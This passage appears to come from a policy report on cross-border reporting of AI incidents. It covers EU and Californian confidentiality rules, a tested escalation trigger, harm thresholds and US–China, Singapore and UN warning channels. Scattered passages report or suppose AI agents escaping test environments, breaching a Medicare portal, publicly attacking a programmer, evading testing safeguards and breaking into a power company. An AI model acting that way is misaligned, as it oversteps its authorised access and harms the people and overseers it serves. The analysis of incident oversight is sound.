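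- they have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection.

If the AI Office wanted to send Japan the full report on Hugging Face, it would first need a confidentiality arrangement with the Japanese authorities. Negotiating one during an emergency would take too long, so the EU would have to conclude such arrangements in advance. Even then, the AI Office could refuse to send the report, because Article 78(5) permits sharing but does not require it.

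The AI Office could send a warning sooner if it left out confidential details. Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules don't affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Officials could tell Japan that agents had escaped a certain type of test environment and recommend a precaution, without sharing OpenAI's code or internal documents. The recipient would find it harder to check the warning but could act on it the same day.

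SB 53 has no equivalent provision for foreign regulators. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending one, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The safest way for a Californian official to warn Japan would be to send the report to a federal agency and ask that agency to forward it. The agency would then have to decide whether to share the report, under its own secrecy rules and possibly with its own reasons not to.

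Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The summaries could contain the earliest signs of danger from an unreleased model, so strict security makes sense, but it also makes a warning less likely. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict such sharing, because a state agency may lack both the expertise to assess the information and the power to act on it. They argue that most of the cost of reporting comes from producing the information, so governments should use it as fully as confidentiality allows.

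China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer might therefore need permission to answer a foreign regulator's questions about an incident. The regulator would have to ask the Chinese government, which could decide how much to reveal.

A developer in another country can usually avoid these obstacles by telling the foreign government directly or letting its own regulator share the report, since many of the confidentiality rules exist to protect the developer. But it needs to know whom to contact. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings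 sooner.

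## When an AI incident should be reported to other countries

An authority that has received a report and may lawfully share it must still decide whether the incident is serious enough to warn other countries about. If the threshold requires too much harm, warnings come too late, and if it requires too little, foreign officials get more warnings than they can read. The International Health Regulations address this with the four questions in Annex 2, but no treaty does the same for AI.

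Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a trigger and test it on ten incidents. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates, looking for ones that recur in the rules for health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields. An official works through the criteria in order, then escalates the incident, issues an alert or discards it. Escalating means seeking a coordinated international response. An alert shares information or offers help to a country that can't cope alone. Discarding means taking no international action, although a national authority may still investigate.

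| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has somebody stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a system? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together | Assess it alone |
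| 5 | Has harm in any recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Do other countries need to help contain the harm? | Escalate, or sometimes alert | Continue |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 and could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

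Officials don't need proof that AI was a cause of an incident to report it. They record their confidence as high, medium or low, and keep a doubtful case open while they look for more evidence. They also don't need to know whether anyone intended the harm, since intent is rarely clear at first. Similarly, countries must report a disease outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

The events in question 3 trigger escalation even if nobody has been hurt yet, like the diseases that countries must always report.

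Question 6 is easy to satisfy because the detailed rules require escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, however mild it is. If a shopping chatbot cost one customer in France and another in Japan €20 each, officials would have to escalate the incident. Gomez and colleagues also give a shorter version of the rules, which requires severe harm as well as spread across borders. This version would exclude the chatbot incident, but it would also exclude one of the cases they count as a success.

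For question 7, officials estimate how much of the damage is permanent, as a number *D* between 0 and 1. If an AI agent corrupts 10,000 hospital records and the hospital can restore 9,500, *D* is 0.05. On the first day nobody knows whether the backups work, so officials use the worst plausible value, here 1, and lower it later. They start high because a country can cancel an unnecessary response but can't recover a missed chance to act. The drawback is that the damage from many incidents looks permanent on the first day.

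In the invented case of the switched-off alarm, AI caused the near miss, the developer still had control and no equipment burned, so the official would reach question 8. Country B's warning then depends on the official's guess about how much harm the overheating could have done. If the official thinks it could have blacked out a city, the near miss reaches level 4 and Country B gets an alert. If the official thinks it would have damaged only one transformer, the near miss may stay at level 3, and the official must discard it under the rules.

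### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues worked through each incident much as cybersecurity teams rehearse attacks in tabletop exercises. They asked which question would have led to escalation and what evidence officials would have had at different times. They then varied some of the facts to see whether the result changed.

| Incident | Result | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on critical infrastructure with Claude Code by a group linked to China | Escalate | 5, severity |
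| Sexualised images of real people, made with Grok without their consent | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | 6, spread |
| AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | 1, cause |
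| Reported use of AI to select targets by the Israeli military | Discard | 2, scope |
| School shooting in Canada by a user whose conversations OpenAI's systems had flagged | Discard | 1, cause |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | 5, severity |
| Poisoning of AI training data by a network linked to Russian military intelligence | Escalate | 5, severity |

The method worked best for distinct events with an identifiable cause. At Moltbook, security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. The company secured the database within hours, so the actual harm was only level 2 or 3. But an attacker could have done severe damage with the tokens, and other platforms might have had the same weakness, so question 8 led to an alert.

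The decisions to discard incidents are less convincing. In the ricin case, nobody outside the investigation knew whether the suspect had used AI. Under the rules, such a case should stay open, but Gomez and colleagues discarded it. They wonder whether officials need a separate "hold for investigation" status. If AI had helped the suspect, question 3 would have required immediate escalation. They also discarded the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, at question 2, even though the detailed rules exclude no field. They suggest referring such cases to another body and at least recording them.

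The test can't show how often the trigger would be right. The same team designed the questions, picked the incidents and judged the answers, and nobody had independently decided which incidents deserved escalation. The data poisoning was also part of the Russian influence campaign, so the sample is effectively smaller than ten. The team looked for high-risk and difficult cases, so it learned little about false alarms among the minor incidents that make up most of an authority's work. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different answers, and recommend repeating the exercise with officials and developers.

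### Why current laws miss some incidents

Gomez and colleagues blame four features of the EU and Californian rules for missed incidents. The text of the laws mostly supports their claim.

Under both laws, a developer usually has to report only after harm has occurred. But a developer that sees its model explain how to make a nerve agent may never learn what the user did next. Gomez and colleagues would require a warning before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can observe both the danger and its results.

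Gomez and colleagues write that California requires a report on stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, but the section they cite covers reports by employees. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, shows that the definition for developers' own reports mentions only "death or bodily injury", and an analysis for the California State Assembly has the same wording. Developers therefore have to report even less than Gomez and colleagues suggest. The law's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger doesn't cover other thefts, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

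The EU's Code of Practice fills part of this gap. As act legal explains, signatories must report cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights within five days. This applies even if nobody has misused the weights yet.

Some legal tests are also hard to apply quickly. To apply the AI Act's test for breaches of fundamental rights, an engineer would need a list of the relevant EU duties, a rule for what counts as breaching each one, and some sign of a breach in the company's data. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For a hiring model, an authority might require a report if the model selects one group of applicants less than 80 per cent as often as another, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators have long used.

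California's general threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is easier to measure but very high. A break-in that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would not meet it. For stolen model weights or a loss of control, one death or injury is enough. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets numerical thresholds that are more specific than the AI Act's vague wording and lower than California's general threshold.

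Gomez and colleagues also object that both laws apply to incidents one at a time. They are right about California, whose law refers to "a single incident" in its definition of catastrophic risk and has no rule for adding incidents up. They are only partly right about the EU. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), companies must report serious incidents and also "widespread infringements", which are roughly unlawful acts that harm, or are likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. A hiring model that slightly marks down one group of applicants across Europe could qualify. But this duty covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, so the objection still holds for frontier AI.

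### When small incidents add up

In January 2026 thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, a rate of more than 160,000 a day. Gomez and colleagues put a single image at level 2 or 3, so an official who assessed each image separately would not have found a severe incident. They reached a different result by grouping the images:

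1. AI was clearly a cause, and the system was in scope.
2. None of the three immediate triggers applied.
3. The images came from the same model behaviour and the same kind of use, so they counted as one cluster.
4. The cluster violated people's privacy and rights and spread abusive content, but reached only level 3 in each category.
5. Regulators in at least twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, so the harm had crossed borders and the official would escalate.

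Nobody could recall the images, so question 7 also supported escalation.

Severity did not decide the outcome because the descriptions of level 4 cover tangible damage and include little about humiliation or distress. Gomez and colleagues rate the same cluster at level 4 or 5 elsewhere in the paper, so even the method's designers did not apply the scale consistently. The scale also does not account for who the victims are, although Gomez and colleagues argue that harm to children and other vulnerable people should count as more severe. Minors appeared in nearly a tenth of the content one research group recovered.

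Timing is a bigger problem for a warning network. The evidence for escalating was that a dozen regulators were already investigating, and those regulators no longer needed a warning.

Small harms can together cross a severity threshold. Suppose level 4 starts at €1 million in financial losses, and an AI bookkeeping agent pays some invoices twice, costing 40 firms in six countries €30,000 each within 25 days. Each loss is far below the threshold, but together they total €1.2 million.

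The official can group these losses because they share a technical cause, the same version of the same agent. For technical causes, Gomez and colleagues count incidents within about 30 days of one another. They allow 60 days when different systems fail in similar uses or harm similar people, and 90 when different models develop the same bad behaviour.

But there may be no official who has all 40 reports. If the worst-affected country has 12 of the firms, its authority sees losses of only €360,000. The six countries would have to exchange reports on small incidents before any of them could discover the large one. This is a good reason for a network to carry routine reports as well as urgent warnings.

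The time limit can also hide a pattern. If the agent failed at one firm every 35 days, each failure would fall outside the previous one's window, and the losses would never form a cluster. This can happen in practice. Investigators linked some incidents in the Russian influence campaign months or years after they occurred, and the rules have no way to reopen an expired window.

### Measuring harm that never stops

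Grouping does not work for standing conditions, because they have no separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues' main example is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe signs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild signs in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

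Neither figure shows how much harm chatbots caused, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. But if chatbots did cause some of the harm, it occurs wherever people use the models, and question 6 will always lead to escalation. Constant escalation is useless, but if officials stop it, they may miss a sudden deterioration.

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring instead. Banks lose some money to fraud every day. They track these losses and raise the alarm only when they exceed an agreed limit. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects.

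Suppose 0.07 per cent of users are normally in distress in any given week, and a developer must report any week in which the rate is at least 25 per cent higher. If the developer checks a random sample of 10,000 users, it expects to find 7 in distress and must report 9 or more. Chance alone would produce that in about one week in four. With a sample of a million, it expects 700 and must report 875 or more, which would almost never happen by chance. A developer with few users could easily raise frequent false alarms, or need a threshold so high that it missed real changes.

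A gradual increase could stay under the limit even with a large sample. If the developer resets the baseline every month, a rate that grows by 3 per cent a month never exceeds the limit but doubles in two years. The authority should also compare the current rate with a fixed starting point. It needs to track the number of people in distress as well, because that number doubles if the number of users doubles and the rate stays the same.

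Developers have to agree on what to count before any of this can work across countries. OpenAI and Anthropic measured overlapping but different things. Both also published one-off studies, but setting a limit requires continuous data. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose agreeing on categories first, then starting regular monitoring, and only then setting limits. Until then, each developer in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

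A baseline can also make existing harm look acceptable. If the baseline is 500,000 distressed users a week, regulators would send no warning as long as the number stayed there. They would need to decide separately whether that level is tolerable, which is more a matter for domestic policy than for a warning network.

### What a report should contain

The OECD's common reporting framework is the closest thing to an international form for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria are meant to help policymakers understand incidents in different settings, identify high-risk systems, assess current and emerging risks, and evaluate AI's effects on people and the planet. Countries can use the framework and still respond to incidents under their own laws. The European Commission wants incident reporting under the AI Act to match the framework wherever possible, so European reports might eventually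 be easy to compare with those from other countries.

A form for studying incidents is not necessarily suitable for a fast warning. A foreign regulator could use the following information on the first day:

| Information | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Product, model and version | To find out who uses it |
| What happened, when, and whether it is continuing | To judge the urgency |
| Countries and customers exposed | To know whether to act |
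| The sender's confidence | To decide how drastic a response to risk |
| A recommended precaution | To limit harm before anyone knows the cause |
| Who may see the warning, and for what use | To pass it on without breaking a promise |

Researchers need the first three items, so a good incident form should collect them anyway. The last three matter mostly while people can still prevent harm, and a network would probably have to add them to the OECD's criteria. The network should also let officials send a warning with most of the 29 answers missing and fill them in later, as financial firms do with incident reports.

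California's form is short enough for a first report, but a developer could fill it in correctly without naming the model's version or any affected country.

### What news reports can reveal

The OECD's public incident monitor relies on news stories, so it would work well for a case like Grok, where victims complained publicly and regulators announced investigations. A small country with no reporting law can also use it to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere.

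Public incident databases are much less useful for dangers that the press hasn't noticed, such as a stolen model or a failed test inside a laboratory. Gomez and colleagues write that these databases depend on English-language media, so they undercount harm in much of the world. News stories also seldom give the exact version of a model, which makes it hard to tell whether failures in different countries have the same cause.

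Developers' data would not reveal every incident, even if regulators had better access to it. Three of the four incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. A French government agency, journalists and a company that audits news sources uncovered the links. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) therefore recommends arranging in advance how AI authorities will work with the institutions that already look for such campaigns.

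### High and low triggers

If a low reporting threshold produced 20 messages a day, in line with the number of incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor finds, every member of a network would receive 7,300 a year. Reading them at half an hour each would take about two full-time officials in each country. Small countries might not have the staff, and officials in large ones would soon start to skim. As with the financial indicators, a lower threshold would catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms.

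A high reporting threshold reduces this work but misses too many incidents. California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would probably have excluded all seven incidents that Gomez and colleagues escalated or marked for an alert.

Two levels of warning are a sensible compromise. An alert demands little of the recipient, so officials can send one on weak evidence, particularly if they send it only to countries that use the product. Escalating means asking other governments to commit substantial resources, so it should require either strong evidence or a danger as grave as those in question 3. Question 6 would then need tightening so that minor harm in two countries leads to no more than an alert.

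Officials would also need to know which countries can't handle an AI incident alone. Under the International Health Regulations, countries report every year on 15 capacities, such as surveillance, using 35 indicators. There is no equivalent for AI, so an official who learns of an incident can only guess whether a country needs help as well as an alert.

Gomez and colleagues warn that a reporting trigger can't work without agreed definitions and data, and that countries may end up with rules nobody can apply if they write the trigger first. But perfect definitions could take years. Gomez and Machado accept that provisional ones would be useful now, and the three events in question 3 are clear enough to start with.

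Countries could then adjust the trigger as they learn from incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes a similar approach to "red lines", limits that AI should never cross, with incident monitoring providing the evidence for refining them. Authorities would need to keep records of the warnings they sent, to identify false alarms, and of the incidents they decided not to report, to identify warnings they should have sent.

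## International channels for AI warnings

Four kinds of channel for warning other countries about AI risks existed or were under discussion in early December 2026. None of them requires a state to report AI incidents.

| Channel | Members | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Agreed in September 2026, with no clear public sign that it is running |
| Singapore's incident-sharing pilot | Countries that volunteer | Proposed in October 2026 |
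| New international institution, with UN backing | Potentially every country | An idea that a group of leaders wants UN members to explore |
| Links between AI institutes and between cyber agencies | Mostly US allies and partners | Running, but for other purposes |

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Most leading frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, and the US and Chinese governments are the most likely to mistake each other's accidents for attacks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Officials then planned talks that the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The Biden administration had held one round of talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

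On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only that they had discussed AI-related issues, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

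Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up an AI communication channel between the US and China, and each government then published its own summary of the agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary, while ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describe the Chinese one.

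| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Most researchers use the term for AI far more capable than any human, and an official who read the American text that way could conclude that almost no incident today qualifies. The Chinese wording avoids this problem. But in both texts the governments promise only to set up a channel, so either could keep quiet about an accident without breaking its word.

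The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The channel would let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese summary did not list testing or human control among the subjects for discussion.

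The November exchange took place if the two governments meant the next meeting between Trump and Xi, as The Korea Times understood it. That meeting was held in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but it comes from a news aggregator and deserves caution until one of the governments publishes a text. If the governments meant a separate working session between officials, there is no clear public evidence that it happened.

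Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Public statements do not yet specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the recipient should do after an alert. Bessent runs the US Treasury, which neither tests AI models nor investigates cyberattacks, so another department would probably have to answer the messages.

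### Would a hotline work?

Supporters of the channel can point to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original hotline used teleprinters, because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. The US sent aircraft to help the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the US was entering the war.

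An AI agent could cause a similar misunderstanding. Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American computers and have to decide within hours whether it is an attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also cites the Cold War contacts as an example of crisis communication. But according to EconoTimes, he argues that the US and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

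The recipient also has to believe the message, and a real attacker might claim to have had an accident too. Suppose the Chinese investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate, and then Washington calls it an accident. They believe Washington would send that message after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after half of its attacks, as cover. The chance of an attack falls only to:

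0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12 per cent

Suppose the message also explains how to shut the agents down, and the investigators think an attacker would reveal that only 5 per cent of the time. The chance that an attacker sent the message then falls to about 1.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a message with useful technical details is more convincing than a bare assurance.

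Such details may be sensitive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that the two countries could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. He warned that distrust could hinder even these exchanges. His approach is realistic and would give officials some practice in talking to each other, but the first serious incident may require them to share more than they ever have.

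The US and China have a poor record of communicating in crises. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

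The equipment worked in 2023, but China didn't want to talk. A government may stay silent to show displeasure, or because its officials are afraid to speak before their leaders have decided on a position. Either could happen after an AI incident. In September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to a Chinese statement reported by ABC News, so officials on both sides evidently know that the existing links are inadequate.

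Washington and Moscow had better results with a more routine arrangement. In 1988 they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night. The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under a single arms control treaty, New START, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Most were dull, such as the movement of a missile to a repair shop, but the staff knew the forms, the equipment and their counterparts' habits. A US–China channel that carried reports of small AI incidents every month would be more likely to work in an emergency than one officials had never used.

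The US may not want that much openness. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reports. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance. Each government could worry that its incident reports would help the other learn about its country's AI models.

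Other countries could also go unwarned. If the American agents had broken into companies in Brazil as well, nothing in either summary would require Washington or Beijing to tell Brazil. Sedensky reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the mechanism sets a precedent that other countries may follow, but a precedent alone would not ensure that Brazil was warned.

### Singapore's pilot

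Singapore has proposed a channel for countries that mostly use frontier models instead of building them. On 28 October the leaders of Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting on frontier AI safety with the European Commission and 22 countries. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

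Participants would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share. Then they would look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports. Wong wanted to use this work to learn what works and build confidence "before considering a wider framework". He also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the work on particular tools and build on existing efforts.

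He wanted the pilot to cover near misses, as aviation reporting does. He pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures. Existing laws may not require anyone to report those failures. The wiki and RubyGems cases support his point, since outsiders discovered both.

Countries without frontier developers could learn a lot by pooling what they see. Suppose a popular AI agent has a rare fault, and each country notices it on average once every five months. The chance that a single country sees it at least twice in a given month, which might make an official suspect a pattern, is less than 2 per cent. If 22 countries pool their reports and the cases are independent, they can expect 4.4 reports a month, and the chance of at least two is about 93 per cent. But they would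 need common categories, or nobody would notice that the reports describe the same fault.

Countries could start the pilot without a treaty or a new organisation, and they could drop any category that turned out to be useless. But because the pilot is voluntary, a government could report minor failures and keep the embarrassing ones to itself. The pilot could then look successful without testing whether members would share bad news.

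The bigger problem is that the US and China might not take part. Neither signed the declaration behind the October meeting when Finland published it in September. Without them, the pilot's members would depend on users in other countries for reports about American and Chinese models, and would learn little about failures inside laboratories. The US has little incentive to share information about those failures, though the group could offer it reports of faults in American products in return.

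Confidentiality rules could limit the exchange even among willing members. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission needs a confidentiality arrangement before it can send confidential parts of a developer's report to a non-EU country such as Singapore. One arrangement could cover several countries, but they would have to negotiate it first. The pilot could start sooner with reports from users and with warnings that leave out company secrets.

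Wong's idea was still a proposal when the leaders met. Experts from the participating countries would have to turn it into a list of categories, a form and a secure system, and governments would have to decide who pays for them. Using the OECD's reporting criteria for the form would save time. Deciding what counts as a near miss would be harder, because including every wrong answer from a chatbot would make the useful reports hard to find.

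### A body for every country

The October meeting grew out of a declaration that leaders published on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate their standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

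The September list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. It includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and Brazil are missing. The declaration stayed open to other leaders. By late October AsiaOne counted 22 countries and the Commission, which may mean that two more countries had joined.

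A universal institution could warn countries that the smaller groups leave out. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria did not sign in September and have no seat in the US–China talks, though millions of their citizens use the same models as Americans and Europeans. It would also help if the institution had WHO's power to ask governments about unofficial reports. If researchers in Nairobi found that an American company's agents had taken over a server, the institution could ask the US government for an explanation on behalf of every member, and Kenya would not have to confront the US alone.

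The declaration is much weaker, since it only asks UN members to explore the idea and doesn't mention a notification duty or a deadline. The proposal to bring states together when a model reaches a capability threshold is more novel, because they could meet before anybody had been hurt. But somebody would have to measure the capability first, and for an unreleased model, only the developer and perhaps its own government could do that.

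Governments may need years to negotiate such an institution. They can move faster after a disaster, and they adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl. But that convention built on an agency that was nearly 30 years old and on guidelines that experts had written the year before. AI has no equivalent agency. Supporters could still prepare definitions and a draft text now, so that governments don't have to start from nothing after an accident.

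None of the UN's current work on AI provides a warning service. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses existing research and writes a yearly report, which is far too slow for warning regulators about an incident. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI. In February 2026 the US voted against appointing the panel's members, so it would probably be wary of a UN body with stronger powers.

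The UN has something closer to a warning network for cyberattacks. Since 2024 it has kept a directory of contact points that governments can use to reach one another about a cyber incident, and more than a hundred countries have joined. UN staff regularly send test messages to check that the contacts still answer. Membership is voluntary, and members don't have to send warnings. Still, governments could ask their contacts to pass AI warnings to the right domestic office, which would take much less time than building a new institution.

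Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the US, according to Xinhua's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026). He was answering a reporter who suggested that the bilateral US-China mechanism reflected the narrower American approach, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, criticised "closed and exclusive" groups in AI after the US signed a supply chain agreement with nine countries, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

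China has been building its own group, though. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships in July with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South. Its support for a universal system would be more persuasive if it promised to report its own developers' accidents to that system.

### AI institutes and cyber agencies

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already work with similar bodies abroad. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

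The new name describes the mandate fairly well. Members work on better ways to test models, and have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. These exercises help institutes prepare for warnings. An institute that receives an alert about a dangerous ability needs to know how its foreign colleagues measured it. Otherwise, if it gets a different result, it can't tell whether the danger has gone or the tests differ.

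The network also includes governments missing from the most obvious alternative, the group that signed the September declaration. Only five of the network's ten founding members signed: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. The US, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not. If the network's institutes could exchange incident reports, the exchange would therefore include the US, which has the most frontier developers.

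But the network has no formal mandate to pass on warnings. Several of its institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access and may have promised to keep the results confidential. Most can't order a developer or a hospital to do anything. China was not a founding member, and the institutes would have to learn about Chinese models by testing released versions. Adding this mandate could make the network less useful for research, because developers might give institutes less access if every worrying result went to nine foreign governments.

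Cyber agencies have more experience with urgent messages. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through an alliance known as the Five Eyes. Their cyber agencies also issue joint public advisories, which any country can use. In December 2021, for example, they published a guide to a serious flaw in Log4j, software used in thousands of products.

Through such a relationship, Britain's NCSC received a classified briefing on the encryption discovery in December 2026, so it could publicly confirm the discovery. A country that had only the NSA's public warning had to decide how much to trust it. No AI treaty required the US to tell Britain, and no committee had to agree that the event met a threshold.

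But the same secrecy limited what Britain could do with the information. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, so a British bank learned little more from him than a bank in Brazil could learn from the news. Withholding the names may have been wise, because they could have helped attackers. If the danger had been immediate, however, the NCSC would have needed permission to tell companies much more, or a way to protect them without explaining why.

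The case is also a fairly easy test of whether allies share warnings. AI had found a weakness in cryptography, and the US government had no failure to admit. It also had a strong interest in helping a close partner, since the two countries exchange a lot of encrypted information. The briefing therefore doesn't show that the US would be as quick to tell Britain about an American model that had escaped from its developer. It is also a limited guide to handling dangers outside cybersecurity, such as a chatbot that worsens its users' mental illness.

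Intelligence agencies sometimes have a reason to keep a danger secret, even from the people it threatens. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years to break into foreign computers, and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the method. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw against organisations that had not installed the patch, and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. An agency that learns about an AI model's hacking abilities faces the same conflict of interest, because it may want to use those abilities itself.

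### Where the supporters disagree

Supporters of a direct line between governments care most about speed. Bessent wants either side to be able to notify the other swiftly, and two officials can talk without waiting for a committee. But sending a message takes minutes in any of these channels, and deciding to send it takes longer. A sender that needs approval from a president's office may take longer than an institute whose engineers can email a colleague. LaRoche's criticism is important here because officials who have already agreed on criteria have less to argue about when they must decide whether to send a warning.

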